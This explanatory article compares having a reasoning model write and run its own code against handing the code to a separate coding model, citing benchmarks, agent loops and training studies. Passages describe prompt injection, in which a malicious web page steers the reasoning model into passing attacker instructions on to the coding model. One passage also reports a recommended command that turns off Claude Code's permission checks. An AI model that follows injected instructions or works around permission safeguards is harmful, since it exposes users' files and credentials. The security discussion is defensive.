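# Handing code to a separate coding model: reliability, context passing and the risks of running what it writes

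## How a reasoning model gets code written and run

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers often connect these models to a computer that can run programs, so that the working can include code. For example, if a user asks a question about a spreadsheet, the model might write a few lines of Python, which other software runs, and then continue from the output.

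Builders arrange the work in two ways. In an *integrated design*, one model reasons, writes the code and reads the output. In a *split design*, a *reasoning model* works through the user's problem and passes the programming to a *coding model*, which writes the code, usually runs it, and sends back a result. The coding model may be a different model or a second instance of the reasoning model.

### Why run code at all

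Generating text is an unreliable way to calculate. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of random numbers up to 100 digits long. Every model working without tools lost accuracy as the numbers grew, and most got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution mostly stayed accurate, because it usually wrote a short Python script to add the numbers. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the tool's answer.

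Many of the unaided mistakes were carrying errors in columns where the digits add up to 9 or 10. These errors appeared independent, which would make the chance of avoiding them all (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of an error in each such column and *n* is the number of such columns. A random 100-digit sum has about 20 of them, so a 1% error rate per column leaves roughly an 82% chance of making no carrying errors. Accuracy falls in a similar way as procedures get longer. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models a written arithmetic procedure to follow, and average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95.

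Models can recover some accuracy by writing out more working, but this takes many tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation, whereas a line of Python needs a few dozen. So even if newer models can add longer numbers unaided, writing code still takes fewer tokens.

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can set up a problem correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. The researchers took grade-school word problems and replaced one number in each with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, solved 65.6% of the original problems and 23.1% of the altered ones when it reasoned in text. When it wrote a program and a Python interpreter did the calculation, it solved 72.0% of the originals and 61.2% of the altered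 ones. The researchers also compared 25 of the text solutions across the two versions. In 16 the reasoning was nearly identical, so the mistakes were mostly in the arithmetic.

The same holds for other bookkeeping tasks. On a test that asks how many objects of some type a list contains, using programs raised Codex's score from 73.0% to 96.7%. A program can also try a million candidates in a loop or filter a file far too long for any model to read.

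*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) gives a theoretical version of the argument. It defines a model's support as the set of all outputs the model can generate with non-zero probability for a given prompt. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can only shift probability within the support the model started with. The paper proves that adding a deterministic tool, such as a code interpreter, strictly enlarges this support. The proof doesn't establish how often a model will produce the added outputs, which only experiments can show.

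### The loop

A language model cannot run anything. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* put it when the company first attached tools to its chatbot, a model can only emit text, and another process has to act on any instructions in that text. That process is the *harness*: the ordinary software around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the outputs. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, and the software developer Simon Willison gives much the same sequence for newcomers (Willison, in *How coding agents work*). It goes like this:

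1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may call, and the user's message.
2. The model generates text. Either it answers the user, or it writes a request in an agreed format, such as a call to a Python tool with the code attached.
3. A request ends the model's turn. Generation stops, and the harness picks the request out of the text and runs the code.
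4. The harness adds the output to the end of the prompt. The output may be a number, a table or an error message.
5. The harness sends the lengthened prompt back to the model, which continues from there. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no request in it.

In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a working research agent called Ark whose core loop takes only 18 lines of Python, with a cap on the number of rounds so it cannot run forever. Using a small commercial model, Ark solved 8 of 10 small software maintenance tasks, with about seven tool calls per task.

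The model retains nothing between rounds, so the harness has to resend everything. A model's *context* is the text available to it when it produces its next output, and the *context window* is the maximum size of that text, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Codex CLI then replaces the conversation with a shorter stand-in, and Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, writes a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost when this happens. Ark resends only its four most recent steps in full, along with a short list of what it has already read and searched. So even when one model does all the work, its context does not always include all of that work.

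The *trace* is the full record of a model's attempts, including the code, error messages and outputs. Ark writes its trace to a plain text file so that a person can find out later what went wrong.

The *execution environment* is the process, container (a walled-off compartment within a machine) or whole machine in which the code runs, together with the files, network and credentials the code can reach. A *sandbox* is an execution environment that limits what the code can reach, no matter what the code is written to do. OpenAI's first code interpreter ran Python in a sandbox with no internet access. A sandbox does not necessarily cover everything an agent does. The one in Codex CLI applies to the agent's own command-line tool, but outside tools that a user plugs in have to enforce their own limits.

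### ReAct and CodeAct

Two research designs shaped what the model writes in step 2. The pattern of reasoning, acting and observing comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They treat the context at step *t* as the sequence of everything so far,

*c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*),

where each *o* is an observation from outside and each *a* is an action by the model. ReAct adds one more kind of action, a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation; it only adds text to the context for later steps to use. Ark follows the format literally. Its model must write a thought, an action and the action's input, and must never write an observation, because observations are for the harness to supply. Models sometimes write one anyway. Ark rejects the message, asks once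 for a correction, and stops if that fails as well.

The original ReAct system ran no code; its tool was a simple interface to Wikipedia. It did better than a model reasoning purely in text at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%), but slightly worse on questions that need several Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of failures on those questions that the researchers read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the text-only failures and none of ReAct's. However, reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures and only 16% of the text-only ones. Looking things up reduced invention, but the rigid alternation between reasoning and lookups seems to have made the model reason less well.

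*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and disputes that interleaving thought and action helps planning at all. In its tests on household tasks in a text game, success depended on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and even trivial changes such as substituting synonyms reduced it. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but it matters less for the loop itself, which agents now use without such examples. Ark's instructions, for instance, contain no worked solutions.

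Many agents request tools by writing JSON, a structured data format, with one tool and its inputs per request. In CodeAct, described in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the model instead writes every action as Python and receives the outputs and error messages. One action can then apply a tool to a hundred inputs in a loop, or pass one tool's result directly to another. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, code gave the highest success rate for 12 of 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with plain-text actions and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer rounds with code. The weakest models solved almost nothing in any format, and one mid-range model did better with JSON, so the benefit seems to depend on the model's ability to program.

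### One task, two designs

Suppose a user uploads a file of orders, mentions that cancelled orders do not count, and a few messages later asks for the median order value in March. The two designs would handle this request as follows.

| Step | Integrated design | Split design |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model sees that it needs to filter the file and take a median | The reasoning model sees the same |
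| Specify | No such step | The reasoning model writes a description of the subtask: which file, which month, leave out cancelled orders, return one number |
| Write | The model writes the Python | The coding model writes the Python from the description |
| Run | The harness runs the code and adds the output to the model's context | The harness runs the code and adds the output to the coding model's context |
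| Repair | If there is an error, the model reads it and tries again | If there is an error, the coding model reads it and tries again |
| Report | No such step | The coding model reports "The median was 41.50" |
| Answer | The model answers the user | The reasoning model answers the user from the report |

The *specification* describes the subtask's goal, inputs and expected output. The *hand-off* is the whole exchange, in which the reasoning model sends the subtask and its context to the coding model and gets the result back. In the example, the coding model receives the remark about cancelled orders only if the reasoning model passes it on. The reasoning model receives a number but may never receive the code that produced it. The integrated design avoids both gaps, but every failed attempt and error message stays in the context that the model also uses to work on the user's question.

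Systems differ in how much context they pass on. *Agentic Reasoning* (Wu, Zhu and Liu, 2025) describes a research system in which a special token halts the reasoning. The system then sends a request and some of the reasoning context to a coding model and gets back an answer in ordinary language. Claude Code can start *subagents*, separate instances with their own contexts. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent by default receives none of the parent's conversation. The parent passes it a single written prompt and gets back only its final message. A subagent can also start as a *fork*, with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

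### History

Yao and colleagues published ReAct in October 2022. PAL and a similar method, Program of Thoughts, followed in November. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) reported an average gain of around 12% over reasoning in text across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. In PAL, which had no loop, the model wrote a complete program, the interpreter ran it once, and the output was the answer. Commercial products soon let the model continue working from the result. OpenAI released its Code Interpreter for ChatGPT as an alpha in March 2023 and as a beta for subscribers that July, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023). It kept one Python session open throughout a conversation, so later code could build on earlier results.

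CodeAct followed in February 2024. Researchers then moved from prompting models to use the loop to training them to use it. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a single model when to write code and how to use the output. OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April 2025, one of a group of command-line agents that also includes Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents work through Bash, the language of the command line, which lets them do nearly anything a person could do by typing commands. Chat products also adopted Bash. Anthropic built Claude's code interpreter around it in September 2025, and by January 2026 OpenAI appeared to have done the same for ChatGPT, based on Willison's testing. The loop itself has changed little. Valente found that Codex CLI and OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, both still use the ReAct pattern.

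### Two disputes

People who build these systems disagree about whether the reasoning model should write the code itself. Some prefer a split design, which keeps debugging out of the reasoning model's context and gives the programming to whichever model does it best. Others prefer an integrated design, so that the model that understands the problem also sees the code and every error it throws. The better choice depends on how accurate each design is, what information is lost in the hand-off, and whether the reasoning model can rely on a result without seeing how it was produced.

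They also disagree about whether generated code must always run in isolation, or whether approval, filtering or a restricted interpreter is enough to let it run directly. The code may do harm because the model made a mistake, or because of *prompt injection*, an attack in which the model reads a web page or file and wrongly treats text in it as an instruction. The code it then writes may serve someone other than the user. In 2023 OpenAI called proper sandboxing the primary consideration, and accepted that cutting off the internet made the tool less useful. Claude Code, running in a user's own terminal, can use any command the user could. In its current default mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, while other modes ask the user first. A *restricted interpreter* runs only an allowed subset of a language and refuses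 the rest.

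## The case for a separate coding model

Much of the case for a split design comes from Agentic Reasoning, a research system that Wu and colleagues released in February 2025 and published in revised form that July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. A reasoning model works on the user's question and can call three agents: one for web search, one for coding, and one, called Mind Map, that keeps track of the reasoning so far. The researchers chose to delegate coding rather than have the reasoning model do it, because they found delegation more efficient and because it let the reasoning model keep reasoning.

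### One call to the coding model

A call goes as follows.

1. The reasoning model works through the question in text. When it needs a calculation, it writes a special token that stands for the coding agent, along with a short message describing what the code should do.
2. The harness detects the token and pauses the reasoning model.
3. The Mind Map supplies a digest of the reasoning up to that point.
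4. The harness fills in a request template with three slots. The template asks the coding model to write code that carries out the *code message*, given the *reasoning context*, in order to answer the *user query*.
5. The coding model writes the program, runs it and reads the output.
6. The coding model replies in natural language, as its instructions require.
7. The harness inserts the reply into the reasoning, and the reasoning model continues from there.

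Handing code to a separate coding model uses the ordinary tool loop, with that model replacing the interpreter, and its reply reads like another sentence of the reasoning.

The code message is the narrowest of the three slots and covers only the immediate calculation. The reasoning context adds facts that the reasoning model has already established but may leave out of the code message. The user query is the broadest and shows what the calculation is for, which can settle questions such as which units to use or how far to round.

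### The Mind Map

The reasoning context is the hardest part of the prompt to write. A chain of reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so including all of it would make the subtask hard to find, but without any of it the coding model would have to infer whatever the code message omits.

Wu and colleagues address this by turning the reasoning into a *knowledge graph*, a network whose points are things (a patient, a drug, a measurement) and whose links are the relationships between them. A language model extracts these from the reasoning. The system then groups closely connected points and has a model write a short summary of each group. The coding model receives these summaries as context. The reasoning model can also query the graph when it loses track of something it worked out earlier.

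In the order file example, if the reasoning model leaves the rule about cancelled orders out of its message, the rule could still reach the coding model through the Mind Map. This works only if the graph-building model recorded the rule and the summary kept it. The Mind Map therefore makes the system depend less on one well-written message, but also makes it depend on two more steps.

### A worked example: how much oxygen to give

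The paper illustrates the system with a medical question about a patient on a ventilator. The reasoning model has the coding agent calculate one required setting, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes in. It uses web search to find a suitable value for the other, the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. It then combines the two into a recommendation.

The oxygen calculation uses the alveolar gas equation, a standard formula in respiratory medicine:

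*P*<sub>A</sub>O<sub>2</sub> = *F* × (*P*<sub>atm</sub> − 47) − *P*<sub>a</sub>CO<sub>2</sub> / *R*

Here *P*<sub>A</sub>O<sub>2</sub> is the oxygen pressure in the air sacs of the lungs, *F* is the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, *P*<sub>atm</sub> is the atmospheric pressure, 47 mmHg is the pressure of water vapour in the airways, *P*<sub>a</sub>CO<sub>2</sub> is the carbon dioxide pressure in the arterial blood, and *R* is the ratio of carbon dioxide produced to oxygen used.

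Suppose the target oxygen pressure is 140 mmHg, the patient's carbon dioxide pressure is 48 mmHg, *R* is 0.8 and the hospital is at sea level, where atmospheric pressure is 760 mmHg. The three slots might look like this.

| Slot | Where it comes from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Code message | Reasoning model | Find the inhaled oxygen fraction that gives an alveolar oxygen pressure of 140 mmHg |
| Reasoning context | Mind Map | Arterial carbon dioxide is 48 mmHg; *R* is 0.8; atmospheric pressure is 760 mmHg |
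| User query | User | Which ventilator settings suit this patient? |

The coding model rearranges the equation to solve for *F*:

*F* = (140 + 48 / 0.8) / (760 − 47) = (140 + 60) / 713 ≈ 0.28

It would reply that the patient needs about 28% oxygen. Ordinary air, at 21%, would give an oxygen pressure of only about 90 mmHg.

Most of the numbers in this calculation come from the context slot. If the carbon dioxide reading were missing and the coding model used a typical value of 40 mmHg, the answer would be 26.6%. If the hospital were in a mountain city with an atmospheric pressure of 630 mmHg, the right answer would be about 34%. The code would run without error in every case.

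A calculation this short hardly needs a second model, since the reasoning model could write the line of Python itself. A separate coding model is easier to justify when the code takes several attempts or produces a lot of output.

### Where the code runs

In the paper, the coding agent writes the program, executes it through a compiler and returns the result. In February 2025, the README in Wu and colleagues' repository did not specify where the generated code runs or mention a sandbox. Its instructions were to install the software with conda, a tool that sets up Python with the right libraries, and to store API keys (the passwords for paid online services) as environment variables. It also included a warning that the project was still in development and "theoretically runnable".

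Using a separate coding model does not by itself isolate the code it writes. A conda environment keeps one project's libraries apart from another's, but it does not restrict which files or websites a program can reach. Programs also normally inherit the environment variables of the program that starts them, so if the generated code ran as an ordinary process on the user's machine, it could read the keys. This was research code less than two weeks old, and a careful user could have run all of it in a container.

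### Keeping the reasoning undisturbed

The first argument for a split is that programming interrupts reasoning. Writing code brings small problems, such as a missing library, a column with an unexpected name or a date in the wrong format. In an integrated design, the model has to solve these while working on the user's problem. Wu and colleagues argue that a reasoning model freed from this work can sustain longer and more coherent chains of reasoning.

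Makers of commercial coding agents give much the same reason for using subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* warns that "every half-finished thought stays in the context window", which slows responses and raises costs. In its example, a programmer is adding a feature to a large codebase, and the agent has to trace how an existing service handles logins, find a shared function for formatting dates and check whether a similar component already exists. None of these side tasks needs the full context of the project, and doing them in the main session adds noise.

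A larger context window doesn't fully solve this. In March 2026 Willison put the usual upper limit at about a million tokens, but noted that models often do better on benchmarks below 200,000. A model may therefore work less well long before its window is full. Twenty subtasks that each produce 6,000 tokens of code and error messages add 120,000 tokens to the context. If a separate coding model handles them and returns 50-token replies, only the requests and 1,000 tokens of replies are added to the main model's context.

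### Using the best model for each job

A split design also lets a developer choose a different model for each kind of work. Wu and colleagues paired DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They considered R1 better at reasoning and Sonnet better at coding. The pairing made sense in early 2025, when R1 had just come out and had little training in using tools.

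How much a specialist helps depends on how much better it is and how well it understands the request. Let *p* be the chance that the reasoning model would write correct code itself, *q* the chance that the coding model writes correct code when it has everything it needs, and *h* the chance that the hand-off gives it everything it needs. If a faulty hand-off always leads to a wrong result, the split gives better code only when

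*h* × *q* > *p*.

With *p* at 80% and *q* at 95%, the hand-off has to succeed more than 84% of the time. If *p* rises to 93%, it has to succeed about 98% of the time. So the case for a separate coding model weakens as reasoning models get better at programming, unless hand-offs improve as well.

Specialisation can also come from instructions. Anthropic lists "focused system prompts for specific domains" among the benefits of subagents, and a subagent may use the same model as the assistant that calls it. A subagent with a short prompt about database queries, for instance, has fewer competing instructions to follow than a general assistant. This benefit doesn't depend on one model being the better programmer, but it is a weaker reason to bring in a second model.

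### Lower cost

Since the harness resends the context every round, debugging inside a long conversation means paying for the whole conversation again at every attempt.

Suppose the reasoning model's context is *C* tokens long when it needs some code, the request to the coding model is *s* tokens long, and the code takes *k* rounds to get right, each adding *d* tokens. Over those rounds the two designs read this many tokens:

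- integrated: *kC* + *dk*(*k* − 1)/2
- split: *ks* + *dk*(*k* − 1)/2

The integrated design reads *k*(*C* − *s*) more tokens than the coding model, where *k* is the number of rounds, *C* the length of the context and *s* the length of the request. With a context of 20,000 tokens, a request of 1,000 and five rounds of 2,000 tokens each, the integrated design reads 120,000 tokens and the coding model reads 25,000. The integrated design also carries the 10,000 tokens of debugging into every later round.

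A separate coding model's tokens can also be cheaper. Anthropic recommends sending suitable tasks to faster, lower-cost models such as Claude Haiku. A developer can reserve the expensive model for the parts of the problem that need it. Willison adds that several subagents can work at the same time.

Running the split uses up some of the saving. The reasoning model has to write the request, and in Agentic Reasoning other model calls build and summarise the Mind Map. In Claude Code, the descriptions of what each subagent is for take up space in the main model's context, and the program shows a warning when they exceed 15,000 tokens in total. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so resending a long conversation costs less than sending the same number of new tokens. If the coding model needs most of the conversation, *s* approaches *C* and the saving disappears.

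### Giving the reasoning model no execution rights

The last argument concerns security. A model can use only the tools that its harness provides. In a split design, the harness can let the reasoning model run code only by sending a request to the coding model. The reasoning model, which may have read the user's email and a dozen web pages, then has no command line of its own. The coding model's programs can run in a container that holds only the files needed for the subtask and none of the user's passwords.

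Some software for building agents makes this separation easy. AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for multi-agent systems, includes an agent that runs code. In the example in *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent*, a program starts a Docker container, connects the agent to it, sends the agent a message containing one line of Python and prints the reply. Whoever writes the message needs no access to the container. Claude Code similarly lets users limit which tools each subagent has, so a subagent that only searches code can work without permission to change files.

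However, a reasoning model that can ask for any program still has indirect access to everything the coding model can reach. If a malicious web page misleads the reasoning model, that model may pass on the attacker's instructions in a request that looks ordinary. In Agentic Reasoning, the Mind Map could also pass them on, because it summarises reasoning that draws on web searches. The protection comes from limiting the coding model's execution environment. Using a separate coding model makes tight limits practical, because the environment only has to serve one subtask.

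Builders do not always take this opportunity. *Coding Agent*, a set of instructions for an AI assistant in a workspace called SwarmClaw, has the assistant start coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex from a command line. The recommended command for Claude Code turns off its permission checks so it can work without stopping to ask. The assistant can therefore run commands, and the coding agent has fewer restrictions than it would by default.

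### What Agentic Reasoning scored

Wu and colleagues tested their system on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They compared it with Search-o1, a slightly earlier system that lets a reasoning model search the web while it reasons. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Subject | Agentic Reasoning | Search-o1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
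| Physics | 88.1 | 77.9 | 10.2 |
| Chemistry | 58.3 | 47.3 | 11.0 |
| Biology | 79.6 | 78.9 | 0.7 |

The results measure the whole system's performance in early 2025, so they do not show that a separate coding model helped. Agentic Reasoning differs from Search-o1 in its coding agent, Mind Map, search method and reasoning model, and any of these could account for the higher scores. Physics and chemistry questions often require calculation, so the pattern fits the idea that code was useful, but a single model running its own code might have gained just as much. The biology result is very weak evidence either way, because the set contains only 19 biology questions and the difference is less than one question.

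The choice of reasoning model may matter most. Search-o1 used QwQ-32B-Preview, a much smaller model than R1. Agentic Reasoning's GPQA scores average about 73% when weighted by the number of questions in each subject, against 64% for Search-o1. DeepSeek had reported 71.5% for R1 on the same questions without tools. If Agentic Reasoning used R1 for its GPQA runs, most of its lead over Search-o1 could have come from the reasoning model.

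The ACL version adds a result on Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions from many fields. Running on R1, the system scored 23.8%, which Wu and colleagues described as comparable to OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial research agent that had scored 26.6%. Higher scores soon followed, and ChatGPT Agent leads Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on HLE*, a leaderboard with entries up to February 2026, with 41.6%.

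Wu and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. In their summary of the ACL version, they conclude that the ablations support their choice of tools and confirm the value of the Mind Map and web-search agents, but they make no such claim there for the coding agent. An experiment to test the split itself would have to keep the models, the search and the Mind Map the same, and change only whether the code is written in the reasoning model's context or in a separate one. The MSARL experiments, which train separate small models for reasoning and for using tools, come closer to this.

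### Subagents in 2026

The split has since become standard in commercial coding agents, although they often divide the work differently. OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex in March 2026, and Willison found them very similar to Claude Code's. Codex comes with three types, called "explorer", "worker" and "default".

In many of these cases the main model still writes the code, and the subagent looks things up. In an example from Willison, Claude Code sent an Explore subagent to find out how his website displayed changes between versions of a chapter. The subagent returned the relevant file, the line numbers and an explanation of the function, which was enough for the main agent to start editing. In Anthropic's example of the large codebase, the main session also builds the feature while subagents handle the side tasks. This is nearly the reverse of Agentic Reasoning, where the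 main model never writes code.

The popularity of subagents is good evidence that developers want to keep clutter out of the main context, but weaker evidence that they want a separate model to write the code. Some do use subagents for programming, and Anthropic includes this among the intended uses when it mentions keeping "exploration and implementation" out of the main conversation. Researchers have also continued with the idea. CodeDelegator, for instance, gives each programming subtask to a fresh coding model.

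The SwarmClaw instructions are closer to the original arrangement of a general assistant and a dedicated coding agent. *Coding Agent* recommends delegating new features, reviews of proposed changes, restructuring of large codebases and other work that involves exploring many files. For a one-line fix, it tells the assistant to edit the file directly.

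## The case for one model that reasons and writes the code itself

Supporters of an integrated design want the main model to write far more than one-line fixes itself. Their best-known case is "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a June 2025 essay by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The essay is about software projects where several agents work on the same code, but much of its argument also applies to a single hand-off.

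### Code is full of small decisions

The essay sets out two principles, which the blog post *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes. The first is that agents should share their full traces, not just individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions cause trouble.

The request for the median order value in March shows how this can happen, even though it looks complete once it mentions the cancelled orders. Suppose six orders remain after those are excluded, worth 0, 28, 38, 45, 52 and 90. Their median is 41.50. If the order worth 0 was a free sample that should not count, the median is 45. If the customer placed the order worth 90 on 31 March but paid in April, and the user's accounts go by payment date, the median is 38. Any program either counts these orders or leaves them out, even if its author never considers the question. A model that has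 read the whole conversation may have seen a mention of the free samples, but a coding model given only the specification has to guess.

A longer specification helps, but to write one the reasoning model has to foresee questions that usually come up only while writing the code. Anthropic warns engineers about prompts that "falsely assume shared context", and a model writing for another model can make the same mistake. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan says good collaborators keep track of what the other person knows and still needs to hear. Yan thought the models of the time could not yet do this well.

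Yan's own example is a clone of Flappy Bird. The agent building the background might produce scenery that looks like Super Mario, and the agent drawing the bird might draw one that looks like it's from another game. Giving both agents the full conversation doesn't fix this if they work at the same time, because neither sees the other's work. Yan therefore preferred agents that work in sequence, each seeing everything the previous one did. In Agentic Reasoning the reasoning model waits for the coding model, so the two don't work in parallel. But a coding model that starts afresh on every call could still count free samples in one calculation and leave them out of the next.

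Coding tools have already tried a split like this and largely moved away from it. In 2024 many large models were bad at producing correctly formatted file edits, so developers, including Cognition, had the large model describe the change in words and a small "edit apply" model rewrite the file. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous descriptions. By June 2025, according to Yan's essay, a single model more often did both jobs. However, the small model in these systems was much weaker than the large one, whereas Wu and colleagues chose their coding model because they thought it was the better programmer.

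### The trouble with keeping everything

Yan acknowledges that a full trace can outgrow the context window, and proposes using another model to compress the history into its key details, events and decisions. Cognition trained a model specifically for this, but Yan warns that the compression is hard to get right.

After compression, an integrated model also writes code from a summary, which may omit the free samples too, so the two designs differ less. The integrated design still has an advantage on short tasks, because it compresses only when the context fills up, while a split design can lose information at every hand-off. On a task that runs for hours, it is much less clear which design loses more.

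There is also *context rot*, the decline in a model's performance as its context grows. In July 2026, a developer writing at slhck.info still called context the limiting factor, even though the newest models could work unaided for far longer than a year earlier. Cognition now makes the same point about its own product, saying that when one agent takes on too much in a session, "context accumulates, focus degrades", and the quality of each subtask suffers.

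### How Cognition changed its advice

On 22 April 2026 Yan published a revision, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". In Cognition's summary of the new position, extra agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", which means that one agent makes all the changes to the code and the others advise it.

The clearest example is Devin Review, a separate agent that checks Devin's code changes without seeing any of Devin's earlier work. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a detailed summary of the revision, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Cognition gives two reasons why the missing context helps. The reviewer's context is short, so it suffers less from context rot. The reviewer also has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question something that Devin accepted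 because the user asked for it.

This departs from the advice to share full traces. It also shows that a second instance of the same model can be useful even if it is no better at programming. But the reviewer doesn't write the code, and Devin, which has the user's instructions in its context, selects which of the reviewer's findings to act on. We also can't tell from the bug count how many of the same bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own work.

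Cognition has gone further by letting Devin divide a large task among several "managed Devins", which run in parallel, each with a clean context and its own virtual machine. Several agents then write code at once, which seems to conflict with single-threaded writes. Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 interview with Yan and the developer Cole Murray, explains that one Devin divides the work so that the pieces hardly overlap. When Cognition let Devins message each other freely, the result was chaotic. So the working rule seems to be one writer for each piece of code, which would allow a separate coding model if its subtask is self-contained.

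### Learning when to write code

Another argument for the integrated design is that developers can train it as a whole. A model with a code interpreter doesn't always use it when it should. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) compared seven existing ways of getting models to choose between code and text, on 14 tasks and six models. No method was consistently best. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and wrote code for very large ones, but it made mistakes on those in between, where it too often calculated in text. The smaller GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5 switched to code at smaller numbers and got every multiplication right.

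Telling the models to use code didn't solve the problem. In one puzzle, the model has to combine a few numbers to make 24. A short program can try every combination, but models often wrote code that only checked a guess they had already made. These models are old now, but the problem also affects split designs, where the reasoning model has to recognise when to call the coding model.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write code as it reasons if the model is free to run code during its attempts. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) applied this method directly to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no separate reward for using code. Over the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 of the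 30 problems (43.3%) in the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. That was 14 percentage points more than the same kind of training achieved without tools, although 30 problems is a small sample. Penalising code that failed to run didn't help, and the researchers suspect that it pushed the model towards code that was too simple.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, instead began by training a 32-billion-parameter model on written solutions in which they had replaced hand calculations with code and its output. The model then scored 40.9% on the same contest, and 67.0% after 400 steps of reinforcement learning. A version that learned to reason only in text reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps. The model could already run code before the reinforcement learning began, so most of the improvement came from learning to use it well. Its responses also became about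 40% shorter.

### Code-integrated reasoning

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, from May 2025, builds on ToRL and ReTool and describes the process in three equations:

*c<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*q*, *h<sub>t</sub>*)

*r<sub>t</sub>* = *I*(*c<sub>t</sub>*)

*h<sub>t+1</sub>* = *h<sub>t</sub>* ∪ *c<sub>t</sub>* ∪ *r<sub>t</sub>*

Here *q* is the problem and *h<sub>t</sub>* is all the reasoning so far, including earlier code and its output. The model *f* uses these to write a piece of code, *c<sub>t</sub>*, and the interpreter *I* returns its result, *r<sub>t</sub>*. The code and result then become part of the history.

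In the same notation, a split design puts a specification *s<sub>t</sub>* in the middle:

*s<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*q*, *h<sub>t</sub>*)

*c<sub>t</sub>* = *g*(*s<sub>t</sub>*)

where *g* is the coding model. Anything in the problem or the history that doesn't make it into *s<sub>t</sub>* cannot affect the code. The difference also matters for training. In the integrated design, the reward for a correct answer can improve the reasoning, the choice of when to write code and the code itself, because one model produces all three. If *g* is a finished model from another company, the reward can improve only the reasoning and the requests.

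Training this way is less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper identifies three main causes and several remedies.

| Difficulty | Remedies |
|---|---|
| The harness can misjudge where a piece of code ends. If it waits for a special marker and the model leaves the marker out, the code may not run | Run the code as soon as a complete, correctly formatted block appears |
| The interpreter's output doesn't resemble the model's own writing. The mismatch builds up over many calls and can make training collapse | Leave the output out of the training calculation, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate it; remove the usual bonus for random variation |
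| With a fixed limit on calls, the model settles early on a narrow routine | Raise the limit gradually from two calls to four; remove the penalty for drifting from the starting model; let training raise the probability of unlikely outputs by more at each step |

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 38,000 problems and compared it with others of the same size. The table gives the percentage of problems each model answered correctly. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and OlymMATH is a harder, olympiad-level set.

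| Model | Runs code | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlymMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | No | 75.0 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| The same model with an interpreter | Yes | 78.8 | 25.8 | 18.8 | 18.4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B (reinforcement learning in text) | No | 79.2 | 31.3 | 10.4 | 11.3 |
| ToRL-7B | Yes | 83.8 | 37.9 | 29.2 | 28.5 |
| Code-integrated model | Yes | 86.4 | 42.3 | 29.2 | 31.6 |

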